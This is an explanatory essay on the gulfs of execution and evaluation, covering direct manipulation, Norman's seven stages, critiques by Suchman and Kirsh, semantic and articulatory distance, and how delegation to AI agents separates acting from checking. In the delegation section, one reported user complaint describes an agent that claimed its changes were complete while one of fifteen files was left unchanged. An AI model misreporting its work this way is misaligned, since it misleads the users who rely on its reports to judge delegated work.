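# The Gulfs of Execution and Evaluation: Why Some Interfaces Feel Direct, and What Changes When an Agent Does the Work

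## What was the theory meant to explain?

The gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation are two ideas from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines and how to build usable ones. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) introduced them to explain why some computer programs feel natural and others feel like hard work. The paper is about the interface, which is everything about a system that a person acts on or reads, including the keyboard, screen, commands, pictures and error messages. Norman (1986) wrote in *Cognitive Engineering* that "from the point of view of the user, the interface is the system."

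The gulf of execution is the distance between a person's goals and the actions a system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between the system's displayed state and a judgement of whether the person's goal has been met.

Driving a car illustrates both gulfs. In his 1983 magazine article *Direct Manipulation*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman imagined a driver who turns by typing LEFT 30 DEGREES and then types a second command to find out where the car is. To get round a corner, this driver has to convert the bend into a number of degrees and the number into a command, which is the gulf of execution. The driver then has to work out from the reported position whether the car is still on the road, which is the gulf of evaluation. A steering wheel and a windscreen shrink both gulfs almost to nothing. Shneiderman thought many office computers of his day worked like the car with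 typed commands.

### Typing and pointing

In the early 1980s most people who used a computer typed commands to it. Someone correcting a document with a line editor saw one line at a time, typed something like UP 6 to reach another, and had to ask for a fresh printout or display to see what a change had done. Shneiderman compared this to looking at the world through a cardboard tube. The commands were often obscure. On a mailing list for experts in Unix, an operating system, mclure (1981), in *criticisms of Unix*, reported that newcomers complained most about the names and wanted "rm" to become "del" and "grep" to become "search". He thought they were absolutely right. A month earlier gwyn (1981), in *Important article about UNIX*, had warned the same list about Donald Norman's very critical piece in the trade magazine *Datamation*. The IBM PC, which also appeared in 1981, ran MS-DOS, which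 also used typed commands. As late as 1990 PCs outsold Apple's Macintosh by eight or ten to one, according to *Diffusion of Personal Computing Devices, 1977-2025*.

The alternative reached the market in April 1981, when Xerox announced the Star, a computer for office professionals. Smith, Irby and colleagues, who designed the Star, described its screen in *The star user interface* (1982). It looked like the top of a desk, with a small picture for each document. To print a document, the user selected its picture with a mouse, pressed a MOVE key and pointed at a picture of a printer. To file it, the user moved it to a picture of a file drawer. Apple followed with the Lisa in 1983 and the Macintosh in 1984.

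In *The Xerox Star* (1989), several of Star's designers later explained that they wanted people to feel they were working on their data directly "rather than through an agent". They compared this to fetching a library book from the shelf instead of sending somebody for it. When a user asked Unix or MS-DOS for a directory, the system printed a list of file names. Star put the files themselves on the screen, in the sense that the user could manipulate whatever appeared there.

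Users responded similarly to spreadsheets, which ran on much simpler equipment. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet, came out of a Harvard business student's irritation with repeated calculations. It gave the user a grid of 254 rows and 63 columns. If column 4 held the sum of the first three, changing any figure in those three immediately updated column 4 and everything that depended on it. VisiCalc ran on a small home computer that could show only 24 rows of 40 characters, all capitals and digits. The response therefore did not depend on a mouse or on pictures of objects such as filing cabinets.

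None of this was quite new. Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad, a program for drawing on a screen, dates from 1963, and Hutchins and colleagues attributed the twenty-year delay that followed mostly to hardware. Star's specifications make that plausible, since the machine used about a fifth of its main memory (100 of 512 kilobytes) to store the screen image, which it redrew 39 times a second.

### Shneiderman's list

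Shneiderman gave this family of systems its name, direct manipulation. His method was to talk to people who loved a system and look for what the systems had in common. That put some odd neighbours together: text editors, VisiCalc, the Star, arcade games. A short abstract by Shneiderman (1981), in *Direct manipulation*, already had a three-part description. The version that became standard comes from Shneiderman (1982), in *The future of interactive systems and the emergence of direct manipulation*, and has three properties:

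1. The object of interest stays in view throughout.
2. The user acts physically, or presses labelled buttons, and does not have to compose commands in a complex syntax.
3. Operations are quick, small and reversible, and their effect on the object shows immediately.

A year later he added a fourth principle, that a beginner should be able to do something useful with very little knowledge and learn the rest in layers.

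He claimed that novices would learn the basics of such systems quickly, usually by watching someone else, and that experts would work very fast. Occasional users would remember how to use them. Error messages would rarely be needed, since users would see at once whether an action was helping and could change course if it was not. Users would also be less anxious, because they could undo almost anything. In 1983 he added that they would gain confidence from starting each action themselves and being able to predict the response. The arcade game Pong illustrated the first claim. He said half a minute of watching another player was all the training anyone needed.

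The evidence was weaker than the enthusiasm suggested. Shneiderman cited a 1980 dissertation by Teresa Roberts, who found that work took half as long overall with full-screen editors as with line editors. Much of his other evidence was testimony from happy users. He also acknowledged contrary results, some of them his own. In a series of experiments, programmers who had a detailed flowchart did no better at understanding, debugging or changing a program than programmers who had only the code. He added that an icon can take as long to learn as a word and can mislead people about what they can do with it.

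### Why a list was not enough

Hutchins and colleagues liked the idea of direct manipulation but thought nobody had yet explained it. They doubted that "a checklist of surface features" could capture the source of its power. Designers can copy the features on such a list, but the list doesn't explain how those features make an interface feel direct. Nor does it explain why these systems can also be tedious to use, which interested the researchers just as much.

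VisiCalc shows the difficulty, although they did not use it this way. Shneiderman counted it among his best examples, yet Norman described its commands as cryptic and obscure, easy to get wrong and hard to remember, which is more or less what the second property on the list rules out. Norman attributed its success to two things that had little to do with the look of the screen. The grid matched the way accountants already thought about their work, and most early users ran VisiCalc and nothing else, often enough that the bad commands became automatic. Both reasons depend on who used the program and for what job, so a list of its features would not include them.

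The complaint was a little unfair to Shneiderman, who had offered an explanation in 1983. He distinguished knowledge of a system's syntax (which key erases a character), which is arbitrary and easy to forget, from knowledge of the task itself (how to move a sentence), which is stable and carries over between systems. He argued that direct manipulation works because people can act in terms of the task and skip most of the translation into syntax. Hutchins and colleagues later said something similar about the gulf of execution. But Shneiderman's description of how a person forms a command goes only from the task down to the keystrokes. The gulf of evaluation added a separate place for the work of reading the result and deciding whether it is good enough.

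Hutchins and colleagues assumed that an interface feels more direct when using it takes fewer cognitive resources, meaning attention, memory and planning. They argued that wider gulfs take more thinking to cross and so weaken the feeling of directness. They suggested that the feeling is "inversely proportional" to the effort, but this is best read loosely, because they reported no experiment, proposed no unit for either quantity, and said they knew of no way to measure the trade-offs involved.

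If directness depends on effort, it cannot belong to the interface alone, because the same program may demand little thought for one task and a great deal for another. Directness also changes with practice. Someone who has used an awkward system for years may find it perfectly direct, and Hutchins and colleagues warned that the designer can't take full credit for that. They also treated the sense of handling the objects themselves as an ingredient of directness separate from effort.

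### Whose idea it was

Norman credited Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins with the idea of the gulfs, though it is often attributed to him alone. The joint paper came out in 1985 in the first volume of the journal *Human-Computer Interaction*, and a version of it became a chapter of *User Centered System Design*, a 1986 book that Norman edited with Stephen Draper. In a footnote to his own chapter in that book, *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman wrote that Hollan and Hutchins had emphasized the discrepancy between user and system and suggested thinking of it as a gulf that the user and the designer have to bridge. They made the suggestion during one of the many revisions of the joint chapter. From his earlier work, Norman contributed a theory of action that breaks the crossing of each gulf into stages.

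### When something else does the work

In every example so far, the person who wants the result is also the one who acts. Star's designers wanted it that way. In *Direct manipulation*, a companion piece to the designers' retrospective, Johnson and Roberts (1989) observed that interfaces like Star's lead people to think of computers as tools, while interfaces that take ordinary language lead them to think of "assistants, agents, or coworkers". They were curious to see which kind people would prefer.

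Norman saw the appeal of both direct manipulation and intelligent tools. He admired the *Pinball Construction Set*, a program for building pinball games by moving the parts around on the screen, and his four-year-old son could use it with almost no training. But neither of them could build a decent game. Balls got stuck in corners, and each repair exposed another fault. Norman wished the tools were intelligent enough to do what he intended rather than what he did, but he also saw that an intelligent tool makes its user a bystander if it gives no sign of what it is doing.

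Software of roughly the kind he was wishing for now exists. An agent, here, is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal a person has given it. Delegation means giving a task to an agent, including some of the decisions about how to do it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) traces the idea to early work on software agents and automation, which graded delegation by how much of the task the delegate decides. Current agents decide a large share of it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request such as "fix a piece of code" leaves the method open, so the user can't avoid giving the agent discretion along with the work.

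The theory describes people acting for themselves, so it fits delegation awkwardly. A driver sees the road shift with every small turn of the wheel, so steering and checking are practically one activity. Delegation separates acting from checking. The user states a goal, the agent acts, and the user then has to judge the outcome of steps they did not choose and may never have seen.

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) gives a first idea of how delegating to an AI assistant changes the work. In this experiment, 73 undergraduates carried out sixteen small tasks in a web application, such as creating a post or finding and deleting a user. One group worked by hand, another was told to rely on an AI assistant as much as possible, and a third could do either. The first group averaged about ten clicks and the second under six. Average time per task was nearly the same,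 at 48.2 seconds in the first group and 46.6 in the second, and the difference was not statistically significant. These times included phrasing the request, waiting for the assistant and verifying the result. The researchers did not time those parts separately, and many people rarely used the assistant even when told to prefer it, so we can't tell from these figures why the drop in clicks did not bring a similar drop in time.

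Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users short scenarios, drawn from complaints on Reddit, in which agents failed at delegated work. The failures these users rated as more serious tended to be the ones they thought harder to notice. In one of the complaints, a user described finding out later that an agent had left one of the fifteen files involved unchanged, though it had reported its changes as complete.

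## What are the two gulfs, and how does a person cross them?

Norman based his 1986 theory of action on a mismatch between how people think about a task and how machines work. People think in psychological variables, such as how warm the bath is or whether a letter looks right. Machines change physical variables, such as the rate at which water leaves a pipe. Controls act only on physical variables, so a person crosses the gulf of execution by translating what they want into settings, and the gulf of evaluation by judging from the machine's state whether they got it.

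### Taps and refrigerators

The mismatch can cause trouble even with one control and one variable. A beginner steering a small boat by compass moves only the tiller and has to control only the boat's direction. But the boat may turn the opposite way from what the beginner expects, and the compass is confusing too. Norman expected experienced sailors to object that he had described the job in the clumsiest possible way. He answered that many beginners do see it that way, and that a better mental picture of the situation makes the job easy.

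A person filling a bath with separate taps wants a certain total flow and a certain temperature, but the taps control the flow of hot water and the flow of cold. Total flow is the sum of the two, and temperature depends on the ratio between them. Suppose the hot water arrives at 60 degrees and the cold at 10, and the bather is running six litres a minute of hot and four of cold. That gives ten litres a minute at 40 degrees. To reach 45 degrees at the same total flow, the bather has to open the hot tap by one litre a minute and close the cold tap by one. Opening the hot tap alone would also reach 45 degrees, but would raise the total flow to a little over 13 litres a minute.

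The bather also has to know which tap is hot and which way it turns. If the two taps have separate spouts, it is hard to feel whether the mixture is right. This problem belongs to the gulf of evaluation, and mixing spouts solved it. Single-lever taps then narrowed the gulf of execution, because moving the lever in one direction changes the flow and in the other changes the temperature. However, a first-time user may find it slightly harder to see how a single lever works than how two plain taps do.

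Norman's refrigerator was much worse. It had a freezer and a fresh-food compartment, with a control named after each, but both controls affected both compartments. An instruction plate listed a letter and a number for each result (B and 8–9 for the coldest fresh food, for instance) and told the owner to wait 24 hours for the temperature to settle. By then the owner might have forgotten what they had changed.

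In the revised edition of *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman explained that the refrigerator had one cooling unit and one thermostat. One control set the thermostat, and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. He asked readers what to do if the freezer is too cold and the fresh food is just right. The answer depends on where the temperature sensor is, although the labels suggest turning the freezer control. If the sensor is in the fresh-food compartment, the thermostat holds that compartment steady, so sending less air to the freezer may be enough. If it is in the freezer, the owner probably has to change both controls. Nothing on the refrigerator showed where the sensor was or which control did which job, and Norman could not set the temperatures accurately even though he was sure he understood the mechanism.

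Norman wrote the general case with two control mechanisms, M1 and M2, two physical variables, V1 and V2, and a system state, S:

V1 = f(M1, M2)

V2 = g(M1, M2)

S = h(V1, V2)

The functions f and g describe how the controls affect each variable, and h describes how the variables make up S, the state of the whole system. The person must then interpret S, a step for which he wrote no equation. In the bath, f and g are simple because each tap affects only one flow. The difficulty comes in interpretation, since neither flow is what the bather cares about. In the refrigerator, the difficulty is in f and g. If V1 and V2 are the temperatures of the two compartments, they are what the owner cares about, but each depends on both controls.

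To act, a person has to work backwards through this chain. They start from the result they want, decide which state of the system would count as that result, and then find the settings that would produce that state. Mathematically, they have to invert the functions, and there may be several answers or none. To evaluate, they follow the last step forwards, from the state to its meaning for them. If the result is wrong and they want to know why, they also have to think about f, g and h. The notation shows where difficulty can enter, but not how wide either gulf is.

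### The seven stages

Norman divided crossing the gulfs into seven stages, and in 2013 he gave most of them shorter names. The table uses his 2013 example of a man reading in an armchair at dusk and extends it to cover the evaluation stages.

| Stage in 1986 | Name in 2013 | Gulf | Reading at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing the goal | Goal | Neither | Get more light |
| Forming the intention | Plan | Execution | Turn on the lamp, rather than open the curtains |
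| Specifying the action sequence | Specify | Execution | Reach out with the left hand and press the switch |
| Executing the action | Perform | Execution | Press it |
| Perceiving the system state | Perceive | Evaluation | See the room get brighter |
| Interpreting the state | Interpret | Evaluation | Take it that the lamp is on |
| Evaluating the state against the goal and intentions | Compare | Evaluation | Decide whether the page is readable |

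The goal belongs to neither gulf, because a person starts from it and returns to it when crossing them. An intention is more specific than a goal. For example, a reader whose goal is to have light could form any of several intentions to get it. The interface is also involved in each crossing, since its input devices receive the action and its displays present the result.

A skilled person does most of this without conscious thought. An experienced driver can simply decide to turn left, while a learner has to think about the brake, the mirrors, the indicator, the pedestrians and where to put their hands. Norman wrote in *The Design of Everyday Things* that people need conscious attention only when they meet something new or get stuck.

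Ryu (2004) credits the idea of describing computer use as a cycle to Card and colleagues, who published their version in 1983, before Norman. There is also nothing special about having seven stages. Norman used four in two earlier presentations of his theory: intention, action sequence, execution and evaluation. He reached seven by separating goals from intentions and adding perception and interpretation, which made the execution and evaluation sides match. Perceiving now corresponded to executing, interpreting to specifying, and evaluating to forming an intention. He thought this analysis was richer and more satisfactory, but he offered no experiment that supported these seven stages over some other set.

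### One letter, four intentions

Turning on a lamp takes one trip round the cycle. Most work takes many, and Norman's example of a letter shows how they fit inside one another. Someone has written a letter on a computer and printed a draft. The overall goal is to convey a message to the person who will read it, but the draft doesn't look right. The writer forms an intention, which leads to others:

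1. Improve the appearance of the letter.
2. Change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs.
3. Replace every ".pp" in the source file with ".sp". (These are codes that tell the formatting program how to lay out a paragraph.)
4. Format the file, so as to see the result.

The first intention gives almost no hint of how to carry it out. The writer has to solve a problem to get to the second and know the formatting codes to get to the third, and has nothing to type until then.

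The writer also has to judge the result at each of these levels. The writer can check the third intention by looking in the file to see whether the codes have changed. The fourth has succeeded if the printer produces a formatted page. For the second, the writer has to look at the paragraphs on that page, and for the first, decide whether the letter looks better. These results can differ, since the writer may replace every code correctly and get perfect block paragraphs but find that the letter now looks worse. None of these checks can establish whether the letter will convey its message.

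Norman called this the problem of level, and he thought the usual displays did not help with it. A message confirming that the program has made twelve replacements would answer the third question but not the first.

Unlike the other intentions, the fourth doesn't improve the letter. The writer formats the file only to find out whether the earlier changes worked. Crossing the gulf of evaluation can therefore require crossing the gulf of execution again, with another command to remember and another chance of error. On a word processor that shows the page as it will print, the third and fourth intentions largely disappear, though the writer still has to decide whether the letter looks better.

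### What the person thinks is inside the machine

A person needs some idea of how a machine works to figure out which setting will produce the result they want. Norman called the designer's idea of the system the design model and the user's idea of it the user's model. Users normally can't ask the designer questions, so they must form their model from the system image, which is everything visible of the system, including its manuals and messages. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, he also included advertisements, salespeople's explanations and articles the user may have read.

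The refrigerator's system image was misleading. Two compartments and two controls with matching names suggested two independent cooling systems, so its owners reasonably formed the wrong model. Norman never learned why General Electric designed it that way, but he thought the designers might have believed the true mechanism would be too complicated for people.

A user's model does not have to be accurate to be useful. Computers have no actual folders in them, but the idea of folders helps people find their files. A model causes trouble when it no longer matches what the system does. For example, someone who thinks a document is on their own device, when it is on a distant computer, will be baffled if the network fails and they can't save the text still on their screen.

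Norman thought these models mattered most when people were learning a system or trying to find out what had gone wrong with it. In his example, a landlady couldn't open a filing cabinet. She knew what she wanted and which drawer to pull, but when pulling failed, she didn't know what else to try, and she apologized for being bad at mechanical things. Norman thought the mechanism inside was probably out of line, which gave him things to try. He wiggled the drawer, twisted the front panel and finally banged it with his palm, and it opened. He admitted that he had no evidence for his explanation of why the bang worked. Between attempts, he had also seen almost no sign of whether he was getting closer.

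Norman saw only two ways to bridge a gulf: move the system closer to the user, or move the user closer to the system. A single-lever tap is an example of the first, and a bather learning to turn two taps in opposite directions at once is an example of the second. Designers can help with the second by providing a clear system image, and users do the rest through training and practice. Norman put most of the responsibility on the designer.

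The refrigerator shows the limits of moving the user closer to the system. In 1986 Norman thought that a good description of the mechanism, including which control did what, would probably make the refrigerator workable. By 2013 he had a description that lacked only what each control did, and it was not enough. He eventually got a refrigerator with independent controls, each marked in degrees.

Moving the system also has drawbacks, because help at one stage can get in the way at another. Menus remind people what they can do and how to ask for it, but they often slow execution for people who already know. Extra information on the screen helps with evaluation but can distract someone who is deciding what to do next. A clear system image is also easier to achieve in a specialized tool, such as a spreadsheet, than in a general-purpose operating system.

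Norman's model includes little about what happens on the machine's side of the interface. *Norman's Interaction Theory*, a university course page, describes a 1991 extension by Abowd and Beale that adds this side using four translations, and illustrates them with a video recorder. The user may press the wrong button. The remote control may have no way to select a channel that the recorder can record. The recorder may not show which channel it is set to, or it may show the channel with a symbol that the user misreads. The second and third failures are entirely the system's, so the user could not prevent them by being more careful.

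### Do people act on plans?

The stages seem to describe someone who decides what to do and then does it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought this was a poor description of how anybody acts. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) opens with a comparison from earlier anthropologists. A European navigator charts a course and keeps to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before responding. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island without a charted course and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he can't describe his course. Suchman argued that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning comes before it.

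Her main target was artificial intelligence research, where many people thought that a plan comes before an action and prescribes it at any level of detail. She quoted a 1960 book by Miller, Galanter and Pribram, who said that a plan is to an organism much what a program is to a computer. Norman had called that book, in many ways, still the most important analysis of action in psychology, so her criticism bears on his theory too.

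Suchman gave several reasons to doubt that plans control actions. Plans have to be vague, because people cannot foresee the circumstances in which they will act. People often recognize a goal only when they come across it, and then describe their earlier actions as leading up to it. Since people can describe any action afterwards as carrying out a plan, such a description is weak evidence that they had a plan beforehand.

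Suchman compared a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the detail of the land because the traveller can also look at the land. But the map doesn't contain the traveller's skill in matching it to the ground. Similarly, saying that someone followed a plan leaves out how they fitted it to their situation, and she thought this was what a theory of action should explain.

A person crossing a room looks where they are going the whole time, but Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute from the mid-1960s, did not. Shakey moved between rooms according to a plan while a second program monitored its progress. As Suchman described it, this program kept track of the plan and not of the robot. It treated each step as successful and added a small allowance for error. It used a camera to check where Shakey was only when the accumulated error grew large enough.

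Vera and Simon defended the older approach in a 1993 reply, complaining that they did not always recognize their position in the critics' caricatures of it. They had some reason to complain, since even the early planning programs could revise a plan when something went wrong. Suchman's point about tidy accounts is also a problem for both sides, because if any action can be made to fit a plan afterwards, it is hard to find an action that would show people never had plans.

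Her observations of people at work are harder to dismiss. She studied pairs of people using a large photocopier with a computerized help system, and recorded what they said and did alongside the little that the machine could detect. One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They first had to make one unbound copy, then feed it through the machine to make the five. After copying the first page, the machine displayed the next instruction. It was working correctly, but the users saw one copy where they had expected five, decided something was wrong and stopped.

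Another pair wanted four copies of a three-page document but put only the first page into the feeder instead of all three. The machine made four copies of that page and the display moved on. One of the users asked, "So it made four of the first?" She looked at the display, which showed that the copies were ready, and was satisfied. She then put in the second page while the machine was waiting for her to take the originals out, and neither could go on.

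Norman's vocabulary describes both failures fairly well. The first pair judged an intermediate result against their final goal, which is again the problem of level. The second pair saw the display correctly but misinterpreted it. Suchman's explanation of the misreading goes further than Norman's stages. In conversation, if one person gives an instruction and then moves on to the next, the other takes this to mean that the last step was fine. The users expected the same of a machine that could sense paper in the feeder but couldn't hear their question. A person beside them would have heard it and corrected them.

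### Goals that form along the way

In *Interactivity and MultiMedia Interfaces* (1997), David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at Norman's university in San Diego, objected to the cycle because people often don't know what they want until they have tried a few things. His example was a scanned picture he had to email overseas. The file was too big, the background was blotchy and the picture needed improving in ways he couldn't describe. He opened a photo-editing program he had used only once before and tried the filters one at a time, undoing each. He formed a definite goal only after seeing what the program could do, and his standard for a good enough picture changed as he learned.

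This is a problem for the last stage of the cycle, because a person can't compare a result with a goal that doesn't exist yet. Kirsh thought no simple addition to the model would fix the problem.

He also pointed to useful actions that don't seem to belong to any particular goal. Cooks lay out their ingredients so that they can see what to do next. People clear away clutter and put tools back, which makes later work easier without being a step in it. These actions change the situation in which the person makes the next decision, an effect that tends to be left out of a model that treats each action as a new pass through the cycle.

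Other actions make thinking easier. In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes together. Kirsh reported that rotating a shape mentally takes 700 to 1,250 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes 150 to 450. Players therefore turn the piece on the screen to see whether it will fit. In another experiment, people counted 20 to 30 mixed coins. Those who could neither touch the coins nor point at them were about 20 per cent slower than those who could point, and about 50 per cent slower than those who could move the coins. Errors fell by 60 per cent when people could point and by 80 per cent when they could move the coins.

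The coin and Tetris results show that people use actions to help themselves think, but they are a weaker objection to Norman's cycle than Kirsh supposed. Norman had already included an action of this kind in the letter writer's fourth intention, which was to format the file in order to look at it. Someone who turns a Tetris piece to see whether it fits could likewise have a small goal of finding out. The photo-editing story is a stronger objection because the goal was missing.

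### What is left of the stages

Norman had already conceded much of this. He called his theory approximate and wrote that stages can appear out of order and that people skip some and repeat others. In a footnote, he added that he did not believe in "clean, separable stages". He also described work that starts with evaluation. An operator monitoring a complex process waits until a needle drifts or an alarm sounds, works out what has happened, and only then forms a goal. This operator has more to evaluate than the letter writer, because the response may work as intended and still be wrong if the diagnosis was wrong.

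The 2013 book goes further by describing goals that arise from circumstances. The reader in the armchair decides to get more light because the room is getting dark. Some actions are opportunistic, as when someone passes a new café and decides to go in. People also forget goals, drop them or change them halfway through. Norman renamed the second stage "plan" in this edition, even though Suchman had devoted a book to criticizing that word. He seems to have meant little more by it than choosing the lamp over the curtains. In the letter example, the first intention is even vaguer, closer to the Trukese navigator's island than to the European's charted course.

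These caveats answer the complaint that the cycle is rigid, but they also make it a weak theory of behaviour. If people can take the stages in almost any order, the cycle can predict very little about what they will do next. It is more useful as a checklist for working out why somebody is stuck. A designer watching the photocopier users could ask whether they knew what they wanted, knew how to ask for it, saw the result and understood it. Norman had practical uses like this in mind, and argued that designers can work with approximate models as long as they know the models' limits.

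The caveats are a weaker answer to Kirsh's point about goals. Norman wrote that evaluating a result often leads to new goals, and that showing the options on screen reminds people what is possible. But neither remark explains how a person judges a result while still deciding what a good one would be.

These objections weaken the gulfs less than the stages, because the gulfs don't depend on a fixed order or a detailed plan. The Trukese navigator still needs a boat that responds when he steers and signs of where he is. Kirsh still had to find the filters and see what each one did to his picture. Norman wrote that designers should concentrate much more on the mappings between psychological and physical variables than on the stages, and Hutchins and colleagues took up those mappings when they divided each gulf into a semantic and an articulatory distance. But Norman's definition of evaluation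 assumes that the person already has a goal to compare the result with. When Kirsh tried his first filter, he could see at once what it had done, but he had no way of knowing whether it was what he wanted.

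## What puts an interface close to a person's intentions, or far from them?

The newcomers to Unix who disliked "rm" wanted to remove files, which is what "rm" does, so their only trouble was with the name. Norman's letter writer wanted block paragraphs and had to replace every ".pp" in the file with ".sp" to get them. A friendlier name for the replace command would not have helped, because the hard part was working out that replacing codes would change the paragraphs.

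Hutchins and colleagues named both kinds of difficulty. Semantic distance is the gap between what a person wants to say or know and the meanings the interface language can express. Articulatory distance is the gap between an expression's meaning and its physical form. The letter writer faced a long semantic distance. The semantic distance for "rm" is short, and the complaints about it concerned articulatory distance.

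### Meaning and form

An interface language is everything a person can express to a system and everything the system can show in return. It can include actions without words, such as turning a steering wheel to set a car's direction. Input and output can be very unequal. Someone using "rm" can name any of their files, but the command normally prints nothing when it succeeds.

Hutchins and colleagues separated meaning from form because most words don't resemble what they mean. A listener couldn't guess what a rooster is from the sound of "rooster", though "cock-a-doodle-doo" gives some help. They thought interfaces had more room for such resemblance than spoken languages do, since a computer can accept drawing movements and produce pictures and sounds.

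Hutchins, Hollan and Norman asked two questions about semantic distance, namely whether a person can say what they want in the interface's language and whether they can say it concisely. A remote control that can't select one of the channels a video recorder can record fails on the first question. Two plain bath taps do badly on the second, because the bather has to turn both to express one simple wish.

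### Four distances

Each gulf contains a semantic and an articulatory distance, so a person has four distances to cross. In the gulf of execution, the person crosses the semantic distance by forming an intention that the interface language can express. They then cross the articulatory distance by specifying the particular keypresses or movements that convey that meaning.

When people read the system's output, they cross the two distances in reverse order. They first cross the articulatory distance by interpreting what the shapes on the screen mean, then the semantic distance by evaluating that meaning against their goal.

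| Gulf | Distance | Activity that crosses it | A short distance | A long distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Semantic | Forming an intention | Choosing "block paragraphs" from a menu | Replacing every ".pp" with ".sp" |
| Execution | Articulatory | Specifying an action | Sliding a mouse left to move the cursor left | Typing the row and column where the cursor should go |
| Evaluation | Articulatory | Interpreting the display | A line that climbs as a tank fills | A column of figures for the same levels |
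| Evaluation | Semantic | Evaluating the result | A dial that shows how fast the tank is filling, for someone who cares about speed | A meter that shows only how full it is |

The activities in the table are four of Norman's seven stages. In two of the others, executing and perceiving, a physical form passes between the person and the machine. Norman complained that theorists tended to ignore input devices, even though some movements are harder to make than others. The two distances don't explain much of this difficulty, since a tiny button can have an obvious meaning and still be hard to hit.

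### A tank of water

The tank in the table comes from Steamer, a program that taught students about the steam engines of large ships by letting them operate a simulated one. *Graphical Interfaces for Simulation* (Hollan, Hutchins and colleagues, 1986) describes how students saw diagrams of the plant on a colour screen, clicked on a pump or valve to change its state, and watched the effects spread through the rest of the diagram.

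Suppose a student wants the water in a tank to rise by 2 centimetres a minute, and the only instrument is a meter showing the level. The meter reads 140 centimetres, and a minute later it reads 143. To find the rate, the student has to remember the first reading, keep track of the time and subtract, which gives 3 centimetres a minute. That is too fast, so the student closes the valve a little and then has to repeat all these steps to see whether the change was enough.

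The student's estimate of the rate is also rough. If the meter shows only whole centimetres, a rise from 140 to 143 in one minute could be anything between 2 and 4 centimetres, so the student can't tell whether the rate is slightly too high or double what it should be. Waiting five minutes would give a better estimate, since a rise from 140 to 155 means a rate between 2.8 and 3.2 centimetres a minute. But by then the tank would have about 5 centimetres more water than the student intended.

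If a dial shows the rate directly, the student reads 3 and compares it with 2, and no longer has to remember, time or subtract anything. Hutchins and colleagues pointed out that the level meter had also contained the necessary information, but not in the terms of the student's goal, so the student had to convert it.

For a student who wants to stop filling the tank at 200 centimetres, though, the level meter has the shorter semantic distance. With only the rate dial, the student would have to keep a running total. If the tank starts at 140 centimetres and fills at 3 centimetres a minute for ten minutes and then at 2, the student has to work out that it will reach 200 after another fifteen minutes.

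### Changing the form but not the meaning

Moving a cursor with a mouse is the standard example of a short articulatory distance on the input side. To move the cursor left, the user moves a hand left. In vi, a Unix text editor where letter keys also serve as commands, the user can press h, j, k and l to move the cursor left, down, up and right. These commands mean nearly the same thing as the mouse movements. The position of h at the left end of the group and l at the right helps a little, but nothing about j suggests "down".

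Hutchins and colleagues thought the mouse was useful because people represent so many things as positions in space, including nonspatial relationships such as which files belong together, and not because of anything special about the device. For other subjects, they suggested input devices that responded to pressure, twisting or timing.

Steamer used both arbitrary and non-arbitrary forms in its output. Students had to learn that a green pump was running and a red one was stopped. It showed water flowing in a pipe as movement along the pipe, which hardly needs explaining. Some arbitrary forms are easier to learn than others, especially if they draw on something the user already knows, which is why "del" was easier to learn than "rm".

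For output, Hutchins and colleagues compared a graph with a table of the same figures. They wrote that the two might be equal in semantic directness, but that someone following a changing quantity would find the graph articulatorily more direct. The two kinds of directness are harder to separate than this suggests. On a graph of the water level, the steepness of the line is the rate of change, so a student can see roughly what the rate is without subtracting anything. Changing the form of the output therefore also gives the student some of the information that the rate dial provides.

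An experiment on a different question still gives some reason to keep the two distances separate. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for 30 minutes. Almost everyone could read the graph, with 96 per cent finding the minute when most people entered and 95 per cent the minute when most left. But only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest.

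All of these students had taken calculus, and finding when the store was fullest required no calculation. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 13, where the lines for people entering and leaving cross. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most.

The researchers then gave a simpler, 12-minute version to another group of students as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a paragraph of text. The graphs helped people read the figures. With a graph, 94 and 91 per cent answered the two questions about entering and leaving correctly, against 85 and 76 per cent with a table or text. On the questions about how full the store was, 61 and 48 per cent answered correctly with a graph, against 51 and 44 per cent without, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

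In the terms of Hutchins and colleagues, a better form shortened the articulatory distance but left most of the semantic distance. A small check by the researchers supports this reading. Finding the emptiest moment in the original graph depends on seeing which of two areas between the lines is larger. When the researchers asked twelve members of MIT's support staff just to pick the larger area, all twelve got it right. The students' difficulty was presumably in knowing what the areas meant for the number of people in the store.

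The students had to work out a level from rates, whereas the tank operator has to work out a rate from levels, which may well be easier. The researchers also didn't test the obvious remedy, showing the number of people in the store. But the results suggest that Hutchins and colleagues understated the effect of semantic distance when they described it as mental effort. In another of the experiments, 32 undergraduates had up to an hour, learned after each attempt which answers were wrong, and could leave as soon as they had all four right. On their first attempt, 16 per cent knew when the store was fullest. After six attempts, 81 per cent did. The rest never worked it out, because they were unable to make the conversion even with more effort.

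### What a closer language costs

The Turing machine has the longest semantic distance of any example in the 1985 paper. It is an imaginary computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape, and in principle it can carry out any computation that a real computer can. But to delete a word from a page of text, its user would have to write rules for finding the word, blanking out each letter, and moving every later character back to fill the gap. The computer scientist Alan Perlis called this kind of situation the "Turing tar-pit", where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy".

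Hutchins and colleagues used the tar-pit to explain semantic distance in the gulf of execution. Some structure has to connect an intention like "delete that word" with the shuffling of bits inside the machine. The system provides part of that structure, and the user has to supply the rest. The more the user supplies, the greater the distance, and in the tar-pit the user supplies practically all of it.

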